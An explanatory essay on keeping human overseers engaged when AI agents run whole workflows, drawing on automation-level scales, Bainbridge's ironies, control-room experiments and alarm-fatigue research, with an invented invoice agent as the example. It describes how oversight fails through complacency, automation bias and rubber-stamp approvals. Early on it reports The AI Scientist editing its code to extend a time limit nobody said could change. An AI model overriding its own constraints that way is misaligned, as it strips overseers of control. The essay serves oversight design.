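# Keeping people meaningfully engaged when AI agents carry out whole tasks

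## What is left for people when an agent does the whole task

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools that change things in the world. It may edit files, run programs, write to customers or move money. Human oversight of an agent means noticing, judging and correcting what the agent does, and the overseer is the person who has that job. Since about 1950, psychologists and engineers have studied people who watch over machines, especially in control rooms and on flight decks. Much of what anyone can say about overseeing agents still rests on that work.

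The difficulty begins when software takes over a whole task instead of helping with one step. Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a week. At first, a tool reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details off each invoice. A clerk then finds the purchase order, checks that the goods arrived, decides whether to pay and releases the money. Later, the company installs an agent that runs the whole workflow. The agent handles 990 invoices correctly but makes serious mistakes on 10, such as paying a bill twice or sending money to an account number that a fraudster slipped into an email. The clerk keeps her job title, but she no longer processes the invoices herself and is now responsible for the agent's 10 mistakes.

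A person who gives an agent a whole task also hands over decisions about how to do it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of oversight that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes delegating action (performing the task) from delegating discretion (judging what procedure to follow). An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asked for and what the agent did the goal-plan-execution gap. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past the researchers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment run faster, although nobody had told it that the limit could be changed. Similarly, the invented invoice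 agent, if told to clear a backlog by Friday, could skip the check that the goods had arrived.

### Three ways to describe the division of work

The oldest scheme still in common use comes from remote-controlled submarines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms when a computer does part of the work. Their scale has ten levels. In the shortened wording that later became standard, they run roughly as follows:

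1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then always reports to the person.
8. The computer acts and reports only on request.
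9. The computer acts and reports only when its own rules call for a report.
10. The computer acts and leaves the person out altogether.

Suppose the hypothetical invoice agent pays without asking, sends the clerk a log of every payment, and stops only when it cannot continue, such as when an invoice has no purchase order. That puts it at level 7. If the clerk had to approve each payment, the agent would drop to level 5. If she instead had two hours to cancel each payment before it went through, the agent would be at level 6.

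A single number doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) addresses this by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. The company's old invoice reader scored high on acquiring information and near zero on the other stages, while the invented agent scores high on all four. "Degree of automation" means both how many stages the machine handles and how freely it acts within each.

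An overseer used to gain knowledge by doing the early stages of a task herself. A clerk who looks up purchase orders all day learns, without trying, which suppliers send sloppy paperwork and what a normal bill from each looks like. When the agent gathers and analyzes the information, she has to judge the final choice without that background.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and sets out five levels based on the role the user keeps.

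| Role | What the person still does | Control the person keeps | The invented invoice agent in this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and drives the work, and calls on the agent for help | Full control of the workflow | The clerk works through the invoices and has the agent look things up |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time | The agent takes regular suppliers, the clerk takes new and disputed ones |
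| Consultant | Supplies preferences, expertise and direction | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly | The agent asks how to treat part-deliveries, then carries on |
| Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Can accept or refuse what the agent puts forward | The agent pays, and stops only when it cannot continue |
| Observer | Reads the activity log | An emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything and never stops to ask |

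On this ladder the clerk is an approver, but an approver doesn't see every payment. An agent at this level turns to its user only when it meets an obstacle, which for Feng and colleagues includes a missing password, a dead end or an action that needs a signature. The ten bad payments may have involved none of these, because the agent found an order that seemed to match and paid. The clerk may therefore never be asked about the agent's serious errors unless the company adds an approval gate, a point at which the agent must stop until a person or another system allows the next action. Adding gates has a drawback, though, because a user who has lost interest approves with less care. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of this level.

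Their more useful claim for a designer is that autonomy is a choice. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run alone on a narrow task. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. If the invented company took away the agent's access to the bank but let it keep preparing payment files, the agent would have less agency. Its autonomy might not change, because it could still prepare them all night without the clerk. A company that has changed one may wrongly believe that it has changed both.

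A standing objection to all such ladders is that they imply people have only the control that automation leaves over. Shneiderman (2020) puts levels of automation on one axis and levels of human control on another, and argues that designers should seek a high level of both. The objection is a good one, because the invented company could have both. It could let the agent pay every invoice unaided while the clerk sets a ceiling on each payment, freezes the list of approved bank accounts and can recall money within a day. But a recall button helps only if the clerk finds out which payment to recall, and we can't determine whether she will from Shneiderman's two axes or from any of the ladders.

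### Bainbridge's argument from process plants

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a plant can expand the very problems with its human operator that the designer hoped to remove. She wrote about process industries, with some examples from aircraft.

She starts with the designer's attitude to operators. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen because people do them well. They often come with little support and tend to include the hardest cases. In the invented company, the agent would pay the routine bills and pass a person the invoice with no order number from a supplier that has just changed its name.

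Beyond the leftover tasks, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve quickly what they use often. They build a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching does not replace practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Losing the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over is called *deskilling*.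 For example, a clerk who could once spot a forged invoice from its layout may be unable to after two years with the agent. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

Besides skill, an operator needs to know what is going on at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Researchers now use the term *situation awareness* for knowing the current state of the work, what it means and what will happen next. The clerk has it if she knows that three invoices from one supplier are on hold, that the hold means a disputed delivery, and that the supplier will stop shipping on Monday. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act before she can build up this awareness.

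Monitoring is harder than it may seem because it depends on *vigilance*, sustained attention to rare events that call for action, such as a lifeguard's attention to a calm pool. Citing experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge states that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. In the invented invoice example, ten serious errors in a 40-hour week come to one every four hours. If the clerk watched the payments at an even pace, 25 an hour, about seven in eight half-hours would contain no serious error. Plants fit alarms to deal with this, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

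The more serious irony, according to Bainbridge, is that the company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet now wants the operator to check that the system is doing the job well. If designers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so nobody can check them in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose answer to accept when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

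The claim about practice seems to apply fully to agents, though the evidence on how fast people lose which skills is a separate matter. The claim about sudden takeovers applies less well to office work. A chemical reactor keeps running while the operator works out what is wrong, but most invoices can sit for an hour while the clerk reads the file, and Bainbridge allowed for manual intervention where a process can be left alone for several minutes. The "impossible task" also needs qualifying, because it assumes decisions that a designer can fully specify, and an agent often works where nobody has written the rules down. There the clerk may have information the agent lacks, for example that the supplier telephoned yesterday to complain about fraudulent emails. She can check a single invoice perfectly well, but if she checks them all, the company gets no benefit from the agent. With 1,000 invoices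 in a 40-hour week, she would have 2 minutes 24 seconds for each and no time for anything else.

An agent's mistakes may be harder to detect automatically than an industrial plant's faults. An engineer can set an alarm to go off when a reactor leaves its target temperature, but no such threshold exists for catching an agent that matches an invoice to a plausible but wrong purchase order.

### How overseers go wrong

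The clerk cannot check everything, so she has to decide how much to check, and people misjudge this in recognisable ways. One is *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, after a quiet month the clerk opens only one payment in fifty, although ten a week are still going wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The clerk is normally in this position, because the office bought the agent to free her for other work, so her complacency need not mean she is lazy.

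*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. Here the clerk does open the payment, sees the agent's note that it matches the purchase order, and approves it without opening the order. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) treats failures of monitoring and biased decisions as two results of overreliance on automation, which it calls misuse. The difference still matters to a designer, because a reminder to look at more payments doesn't help a person who looks and then believes the note.

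The clerk makes an *override* when she rejects, reverses or replaces what the agent proposed or did, for example by cancelling a payment to an unfamiliar bank account. Overrides can also be mistaken. Feng and colleagues point out that when the information is too complex for users to follow, involving them may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how good the oversight is.

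The problem remains when agents improve. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people relax and failures become harder to notice. Bainbridge had earlier suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. With the invented agent, a clerk who approves everything unread is right 99 times in 100. If the agent improves to one serious error a week, she is right 999 times in 1,000, and she cannot tell from her daily work that she has stopped overseeing it.

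### What "meaningfully engaged" means

A person can be present and click on every request yet contribute nothing, so engagement has to be defined by something other than presence or clicks. Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight. *Knowledge* is an adequate understanding of what the system can do, its limits and how it tends to fail. *Observation* is being able to see and interpret what the system does, including the intermediate steps. *Control* is the power to direct it, for example by limiting its tools and data or forbidding certain actions. *Timely intervention* is pausing, redirecting, undoing or stopping the work before errors compound.

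The last condition, intervention, depends on the other three. A pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet in the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, and neglected knowledge and observation. Part of the reason, according to Passi and Singh, is that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

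One laboratory case shows what can go wrong when a condition is neglected. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method was to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range and would have passed a check of the output alone. The team found the error only by going through the agent's steps. This evidence comes from one team testing agents on benchmark tasks, and it did not measure how much oversight improves when all four conditions hold. The conditions are best taken as a reasoned list of what an overseer needs, and they fit what Bainbridge found missing in the control room.

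Someone designing or judging an arrangement can test it by asking whether the person involved could notice a serious error, judge it correctly and still change the outcome. Noticing depends mostly on observation, and on knowing enough to look in the right place. Judging depends on knowledge of both the work and the agent. Changing the outcome takes control and time. The test applies to the person actually in the role, with their usual workload, because an expert with spare time would pass almost any version of it.

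All three parts have to succeed for the same error, so their probabilities multiply:

P(error corrected) = P(noticed) × P(judged correctly, if noticed) × P(outcome changed, if noticed and judged correctly)

Suppose the invented clerk manages 80 per cent on each of the three parts. She then corrects 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of serious errors, which is roughly five of the week's ten. If she notices only 20 per cent of them and the other two figures stay at 80, she corrects about 1.3 on average. A perfect cancel button would then raise that number to 1.6, while doubling the share she notices would raise it to about 2.6.

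The test also distinguishes between arrangements that sound alike. In the approver's role described earlier, the hypothetical agent stops only when it cannot continue, so the clerk's approvals give her no chance to notice a mistake it makes without stopping, and she depends on the log. As an observer, she might find a double payment in that log, but her only remedy would be to shut down the agent and delay payment to every other supplier. With a two-hour delay before each payment and a working cancel button, she could cancel any single payment, provided something drew her attention to the right one in time.

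## Decide how much of the workflow to hand over

The first design decision is how much of the work the agent should do. A company cannot settle this for "invoice processing" as a whole, because the process consists of several jobs, and a mistake in one may cost far more than a mistake in another. The four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000 give a convenient way to take it apart. For the invented company, the result might look like this:

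| Stage | Work in the invented company | Little freedom for the agent | Full freedom for the agent | A serious error that can start here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Read the invoice, find the order, delivery note and supplier record | Fetches the documents the clerk asks for | Decides where to look and when it has enough | Takes a new account number from a forged email |
| Analyse it | Compare the documents, look for duplicates and changed details | Lists the differences it finds | Concludes that the invoice is valid | Matches the invoice to a plausible but wrong order |
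| Choose an action | Pay, hold, query or reject | Lists the options | Picks one | Pays for goods that the company has sent back |
| Carry it out | Release the money, update the ledger, write to the supplier | Prepares a payment file for the clerk to release | Releases the payment itself | Pays twice after the bank's system times out |

The company can set each row separately. It might let the agent collect documents freely, because a clerk adds little by searching for delivery notes, but have a person decide whether to pay or hold. For each row, it helps to ask how often the agent would go wrong, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone later in the process would notice it, and what the clerk would no longer learn.

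Agents blur these stages more than older machines did. An agent that finds two possible purchase orders and opens only one has already made a choice while supposedly gathering information. If it then reports "matches order, ready to pay", the clerk formally decides whether to pay, but without knowing about the other order. The setting for a stage therefore has to cover what the agent passes on as well as who makes the decision. A clerk who receives both orders, with the differences marked, still has a real choice.

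The settings can also differ between invoices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching human involvement to the stakes, with people reviewing the overall results, watching for exceptions, and approving individual decisions only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are affected. It argues that approving every action is "impossible by construction" because an agent plans and acts across a long task. That is too strong for a short task, but the arithmetic supports it here. If the invented agent takes a dozen actions per invoice, such as opening a file or querying a database, the clerk would have 12 seconds for each of 12,000 weekly requests.

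### What more automation does to the people who remain

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published the main attempt to measure how the division of work affects people, a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier experiments. They asked whether a higher degree of automation helps while the machine works and hurts when it fails. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall" (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, 2020).

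Onnasch and colleagues found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. No common unit exists for the degree, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment, with fully manual work at rank 0. A condition ranked higher if the machine had more freedom within a stage, worked at a later stage, or covered more stages. This rule cannot rank a tool that analyses invoices with complete freedom against one that only suggests whether to pay them, because the first has more freedom but the second works at a later stage. None of the 18 experiments contained such a pair.

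They then ranked the conditions in each experiment on each outcome, counting two conditions as tied unless they differed by a statistically significant amount. For each outcome they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 if the outcome rises in step with automation, −1 if it falls in step, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. They then averaged the correlations across experiments.

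| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | p-value | How the experiments split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | .0005 | 12 up, 3 no relation, 1 down |
| Performance on return to manual | 9 | −.337 | .031 | 1 up, 3 no relation, 5 down |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 | 2 up, 4 no relation, 5 down |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 | 2 up, 4 no relation, 6 down |

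The gain in routine work is the best-supported result. The losses are smaller and less consistent, and the fall in workload just misses the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. These figures show the direction of the effects, not their size. A correlation of −.337 does not mean people perform 34 per cent worse, and nobody can convert it into a number of missed invoices.

*Return to manual* is the moment when a person must do the task by hand because the automation has failed or been stopped. In the invented company, this happens when the agent is down one morning and the clerk has to process 200 invoices herself. Catching a wrong payment while the agent is running is a different job. Onnasch and colleagues counted failures of that kind, such as following wrong advice without noticing, as signs of poor situation awareness. The −.294 is therefore the more relevant figure for the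 clerk's ordinary week, but it is also the less well supported of the two, since four experiments showed no relation and two showed the opposite one.

Their most useful finding for a designer is that the losses occur when automation goes from only gathering and analysing information to also selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average correlation with routine performance rose to +.68, and the correlation with performance on return to manual fell to −.90. Onnasch and colleagues' explanation is that people stop thinking about the state of the work when the machine chooses the action for them, and that they remember better what they have produced themselves.

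A whole-task agent crosses this boundary by definition, since it decides to pay and then pays. If the invented company worries most about days when the agent is down, the finding is a reason to leave some real choices with the clerk, such as whether to pay invoices from new suppliers. But the −.90 is weaker evidence than it seems, because only two of the six experiments have a return-to-manual result in the meta-analysis's table, and both came from a group that included two of its authors. The losses could plausibly start at this boundary, but two laboratory experiments cannot establish that for every kind of work.

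The meta-analysis also does not support the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree below which the benefits came without risk, so each increase in automation seemed to improve routine performance at some risk to performance after a failure.

### A nuclear control room that did not fit the pattern

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and most of the tasks were simple enough to learn in a laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the same predictions on licensed nuclear operators. The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the behaviour of a whole plant. They tested the pressure-relief system using a computerised procedure system, which the researchers set to four degrees of automation, from manual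 upwards. In each scenario a relief valve failed to close, and the crew had to find the fault and deal with it.

The crews handled the failure about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not change detectably. Their situation awareness rose with automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that system designers should be cautious about applying results from simple work to complex work.

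Wickens, Onnasch and two other researchers replied that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which predicts trouble when the automation fails, for example when a procedure system recommends a wrong step. Their main objection is that the simulated failure was in one of the plant's valves, while the procedure system kept working. They point out that it would not be surprising if a better procedure system helped crews manage a fault somewhere else.

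They also doubted the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and handling failures. With only eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference in how crews dealt with the fault.

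The operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off, as they reported more trouble staying in touch with the work when automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning list this result as support for the lumberjack model in their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. By their measure of effect size, the degree of automation accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in those ratings, compared with about 30 per cent of the variation in situation awareness, which rose with automation. Wickens and colleagues thought the 2020 paper gave the ratings too little weight.

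Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To address the objection about the number of crews, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which gave the analysis a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. Response time and task performance still did not differ significantly between the degrees of automation (p = .78 and p = .70). They also maintain that the stuck valve did stop the automation, because the procedure system could not move to the next step until someone had dealt with the valve. The ratings, they suggest, may just reflect operators' dislike of unfamiliar equipment.

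The extra data weaken the complaint about sample size, at least for performance, but they still lack a measure of routine work. An earlier experiment in the slides partly fills that gap. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient, and the researchers found no loss in performance after failures. But most participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed crews, and the reported statistics imply only about six participants if each worked at all three degrees of automation.

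In the invented company, an invoice with no purchase order is like the stuck valve in the nuclear study. The agent stops, the clerk can see that it has stopped, and the cause lies in the paperwork. The study gives some reason to think that trained people cope with such cases even when a machine does most of the work. The ten serious errors are different because the agent makes the mistake itself and carries on. The study did not test whether crews would notice a procedure system confidently recommending the wrong step, so it does not show that the clerk would notice a confident wrong match.

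### Newer control-room experiments

Some engineers hoped to avoid the trade-off by letting operators decide from moment to moment what to delegate. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues tested this idea at Idaho National Laboratory (*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, 2015). They used a simulated chemical plant simple enough for psychology students to run after brief training, and compared four arrangements. In the manual one, the operator did everything. In the intermediate one, the machine proposed actions and carried out whichever the operator chose. In the adaptable one, the operator could hand over any of four main tasks and take them back. In the automatic one, the machine did everything while the operator watched.

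A first experiment with 101 students found no difference between the intermediate and adaptable arrangements. The second, with a revised simulator and faults in the automation, showed the lumberjack pattern, in which more automation improved results in normal running but worsened both results and awareness when faults occurred. Operators who could choose what to delegate did better in normal running than those with the intermediate arrangement, but they were no better at noticing or handling faults. A switch that lets the invented clerk take back any supplier may be worth having for other reasons, but these results don't support relying on it to keep her alert to the agent's mistakes.

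Other experiments have looked at the narrower step from management by consent, where the machine waits for approval, to management by exception, where it goes ahead except in specified situations and the operator may intervene. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two simulator experiments on emergency procedures in which management by exception did not reliably make the operator's job easier. In some scenarios, it increased workload and the feeling of time pressure, particularly on the less complex tasks. It also produced faster responses on some tasks but not all.

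*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* reports similar results from an experiment with students. Their average rating of time pressure rose from 19 under consent to 28 under exception, while overall workload did not change significantly. They also responded about a fifth faster to a secondary task, which suggests that they had some attention to spare. The extra time pressure may come from feeling that they had to keep up with a machine that would not wait for them. In the invented company, a two-hour veto window would save the clerk 1,000 clicks a week but set a deadline for stopping each payment.

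The best degree of automation is still unclear. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared several degrees in a simulated steam-generator task. Two neighbouring settings, "consensual operation" and "high automation", gave the best combined results. By contrast, Hall and colleagues (2023) compared three types of computer-based procedure and found some advantages for the type that displayed the plant's readings but did not include the controls for acting on them. This fits the idea of automating information and leaving action to a person, although Hall and colleagues say their predictions were only partly supported. The two experiments used different tasks and different machines, so there is no reason to expect one best setting for both.

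How much of the machine's work the operator can see may matter as much as the degree of automation. Simulator researchers examined this question in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019).

### Whether level scales help a designer

Jamieson and Skraaning's broader objection, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), is that scales of automation give designers little practical help. This objection would stand even if the lumberjack effect were real. They begin with the four experiments in the meta-analysis that did not rely on students. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine flying. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any outcome. The other two experiments used military personnel, in one case working outside their own specialism. One of these groups did worse with more automation in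 routine work, and the other showed no effect.

That is weak support for predictions about professional work, and also weak evidence against them, because the meta-analysis counted any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie. Small experiments will therefore tend towards zero even if automation has an effect.

The practical examples are harder to dismiss. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had defined levels of automation for their pilots as a simple hierarchy. After using the definitions in training and in flight, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently and in many combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. In oil drilling, a software architect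 asked a workshop of engineers in 2014 whether any of them found the levels useful, and none said yes.

Researchers have had the same trouble in the laboratory. In a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic devices had done, using formulas based on how often each device acted, for how long, and how much work the operators did by hand. The results differed from one formula to another and from the experts' classification. They concluded that almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula.

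An agent's permissions can be set independently of one another, as an aircraft's functions can. The invented agent may read every email, pay known suppliers up to 5,000 pounds, pay nobody new, and write to suppliers only from a template. No single level captures all those details. The newer scales for AI agents also measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on how well the agent performs its task, on the agent's role towards the user, and on the user's role towards the agent. If a vendor describes its product as "level 3", the buyer needs to know which scale the vendor is using and what the agent may do without asking.

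Jamieson and Skraaning also list questions that the scales leave out. When they worked on designs for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many small automatic systems or with one that coordinates the rest. They also had to decide whether one crew member should handle the exchange with the machine or the whole crew should follow it. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels of automation. A company with separate agents for matching, payment and supplier queries would face both questions.

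Wickens (2017) defends the scales in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can answer some of the doubts about its use in design. A designer can accept much of the criticism and still use the four stages as a checklist. Working through them, the company has to state who chooses between paying and holding an invoice, which "the agent handles invoices" leaves open. The company still needs figures from its own work to estimate how many errors a clerk will miss, because the stages do not predict that.

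### What two designs would cost

A simple calculation shows which figures matter. Suppose the invented company lets its agent do everything up to payment and is considering two ways to check its work. A full review, in which people examine all 1,000 invoices before payment, takes 50 hours a week, at three minutes per invoice. A targeted sample, in which the clerk examines only the invoices that seem riskiest, such as those with new bank details, takes 8 hours. An hour of review costs 40 pounds, and a serious error that gets through costs 2,000 pounds on average.

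The designs also differ in their *detection rate*, the share of the agent's real errors that the overseer catches. Assume that full review catches 7 errors in 10 and the sample catches 2 in 10, and that every error caught costs nothing further. Then

weekly cost = review hours × 40 + errors × (1 − detection rate) × 2,000

With 10 serious errors a week, full review costs 2,000 pounds in wages and lets through 3 errors, which cost 6,000 pounds. Reviewing the sample costs 320 pounds in wages but lets through 8 errors, which cost 16,000 pounds.

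| Serious errors per week | Full review | Targeted sample | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £8,000 | £16,320 | Full review, by £8,320 |
| 1 | £2,600 | £1,920 | Targeted sample, by £680 |

Full review costs 1,680 pounds more in wages each week, but it catches an additional half of all the agent's errors. Each error caught saves 2,000 pounds, so full review saves an average of 1,000 pounds for every error the agent makes. The two designs therefore cost the same at 1,680 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.7 errors a week, and full review is cheaper above that.

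At one error a week, checking a sample is cheaper than full review however careful the reviewers are. Even if they caught every error, full review would cost 2,000 pounds in wages, compared with 1,920 pounds for the sample. At these prices, a company with an agent that reliable could not justify full review by urging reviewers to concentrate harder. At 10 errors a week, full review is cheaper as long as it catches more than about 28 per cent of the errors, though automation bias might conceivably push reviewers that low.

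Wages and hours are easy to find out, but the number of errors and the detection rate are much harder, partly because the company usually learns about errors by detecting them. Suppose the targeted sample turns up 2 serious errors a week. The agent may be making 10, of which the clerk catches a fifth, or 4, of which she catches half. In the first case, full review would save 8,320 pounds a week. In the second, if full review still caught 7 in 10, it would cost about the same as the sample, 4,400 pounds against 4,320. The clerk's records look the same in both cases. The company can tell which case it is in only by measuring the detection rate directly, for instance by putting known mistakes into the work and counting how many the clerk finds.

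The average loss is also uncertain because a few errors may account for much of it. Suppose 99 missed errors in 100 cost 1,000 pounds each and the other, a large fraud, costs 101,000. The average is 2,000 pounds. But if 3 errors get through each week, a three-month record has about two chances in three of containing no large fraud. A manager working from such a record would put the loss at 1,000 pounds per error and conclude that full review becomes worthwhile at about 3.4 errors a week instead of 1.7.

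The formula also leaves out some drawbacks of review. Reviewers sometimes stop correct payments, suppliers may charge for late payment, and 50 hours of review is more than one full-time clerk can do in a week. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that tests of oversight measure, besides detection, the quality of interventions, the time and mental effort they take, and how well the work recovers. Each of these can change the comparison. For example, if full review wrongly stopped 20 payments a week at 50 pounds each and the sample review stopped none, full review would cost another 1,000 pounds a week, and the two designs would break even at about 2.7 errors a week instead of 1.7.

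## Decide which actions must wait for approval

An approval gate makes the agent stop before it acts, so a person can prevent a mistake instead of cleaning up after it. Even if the invented clerk could answer a request every 12 seconds, a gate in front of every action would soon lead her to expect the answer to be yes, because it nearly always would be. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in people's scrutiny of warnings or approval requests when most of them need no action. Control-room operators and doctors were coping with it long before anyone approved an agent's commands, and their experience gives a designer some idea of how many requests are too many.

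### Alarms in control rooms

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and staff spent about five hours trying to regain control. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from the British safety regulator, describes "a barrage of alarms" throughout those hours. According to the regulator's investigation report, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast to read them, let alone decide what to do.

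The usual limits for alarms come from EEMUA 191 (a guide from an association of equipment users) and ISA-18.2 (an American standard). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their figures together.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
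| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The target is one alarm per ten minutes because the operator needs time to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant respond before the next one.

Plants still far exceed these limits. In 2022, a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, an average of about 52 every ten minutes, and concluded that the alarms contributed to delays and errors. AIHA (2024), an American association for workplace health, reported 281 alarms in the worst ten minutes. The Board asked the standard's publisher to add targets for individual alarm floods. The publisher intends to do so, according to the Board's *Recommendation Status Change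 Summary* (2025).

People can also come to ignore alarms that arrive much more slowly. Before explosions killed two people at an Australian gas plant in 1998, its operators routinely ignored alarms, which arrived at a rate of 300 to 400 a day, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry. That is only two or three every ten minutes. One accident can't show that the rate of alarms caused the operators to ignore them.

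If every action needed approval, the invented clerk would get 50 requests every ten minutes, about the average at the Toledo refinery. Unlike events at a refinery, her requests could wait, but she would still feel pressure to clear the queue because the agent and the suppliers would be waiting for her.

The reasoning behind the alarm limits applies to office work, but the numbers don't, and the IChemE guidance itself tells other industries to calibrate them. A designer can estimate how long a proper check takes and work out how many fit into the time available. If the clerk has eight hours a week for approvals and each takes three minutes, she can handle 160, so the gates can stop no more than about 1.3 per cent of the agent's 12,000 actions.

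According to the HSE page, each alarm should also be relevant to the operator and have a defined response that she has time to carry out. Similarly, at an approval gate, the clerk should know what would make her refuse. A request to let the agent search the supplier database fails this test because her only sensible answer is yes.

### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can follow the warning or override it. Felisberto and colleagues (2024), who pooled studies of interaction alerts, put the average override rate at about 90 per cent. An earlier review by Poly and colleagues (2020), which covered more kinds of alert, found rates from 46 to 96 per cent. These figures show that most of the interruptions changed nothing, but they don't measure carelessness, because many of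 the overrides were correct.

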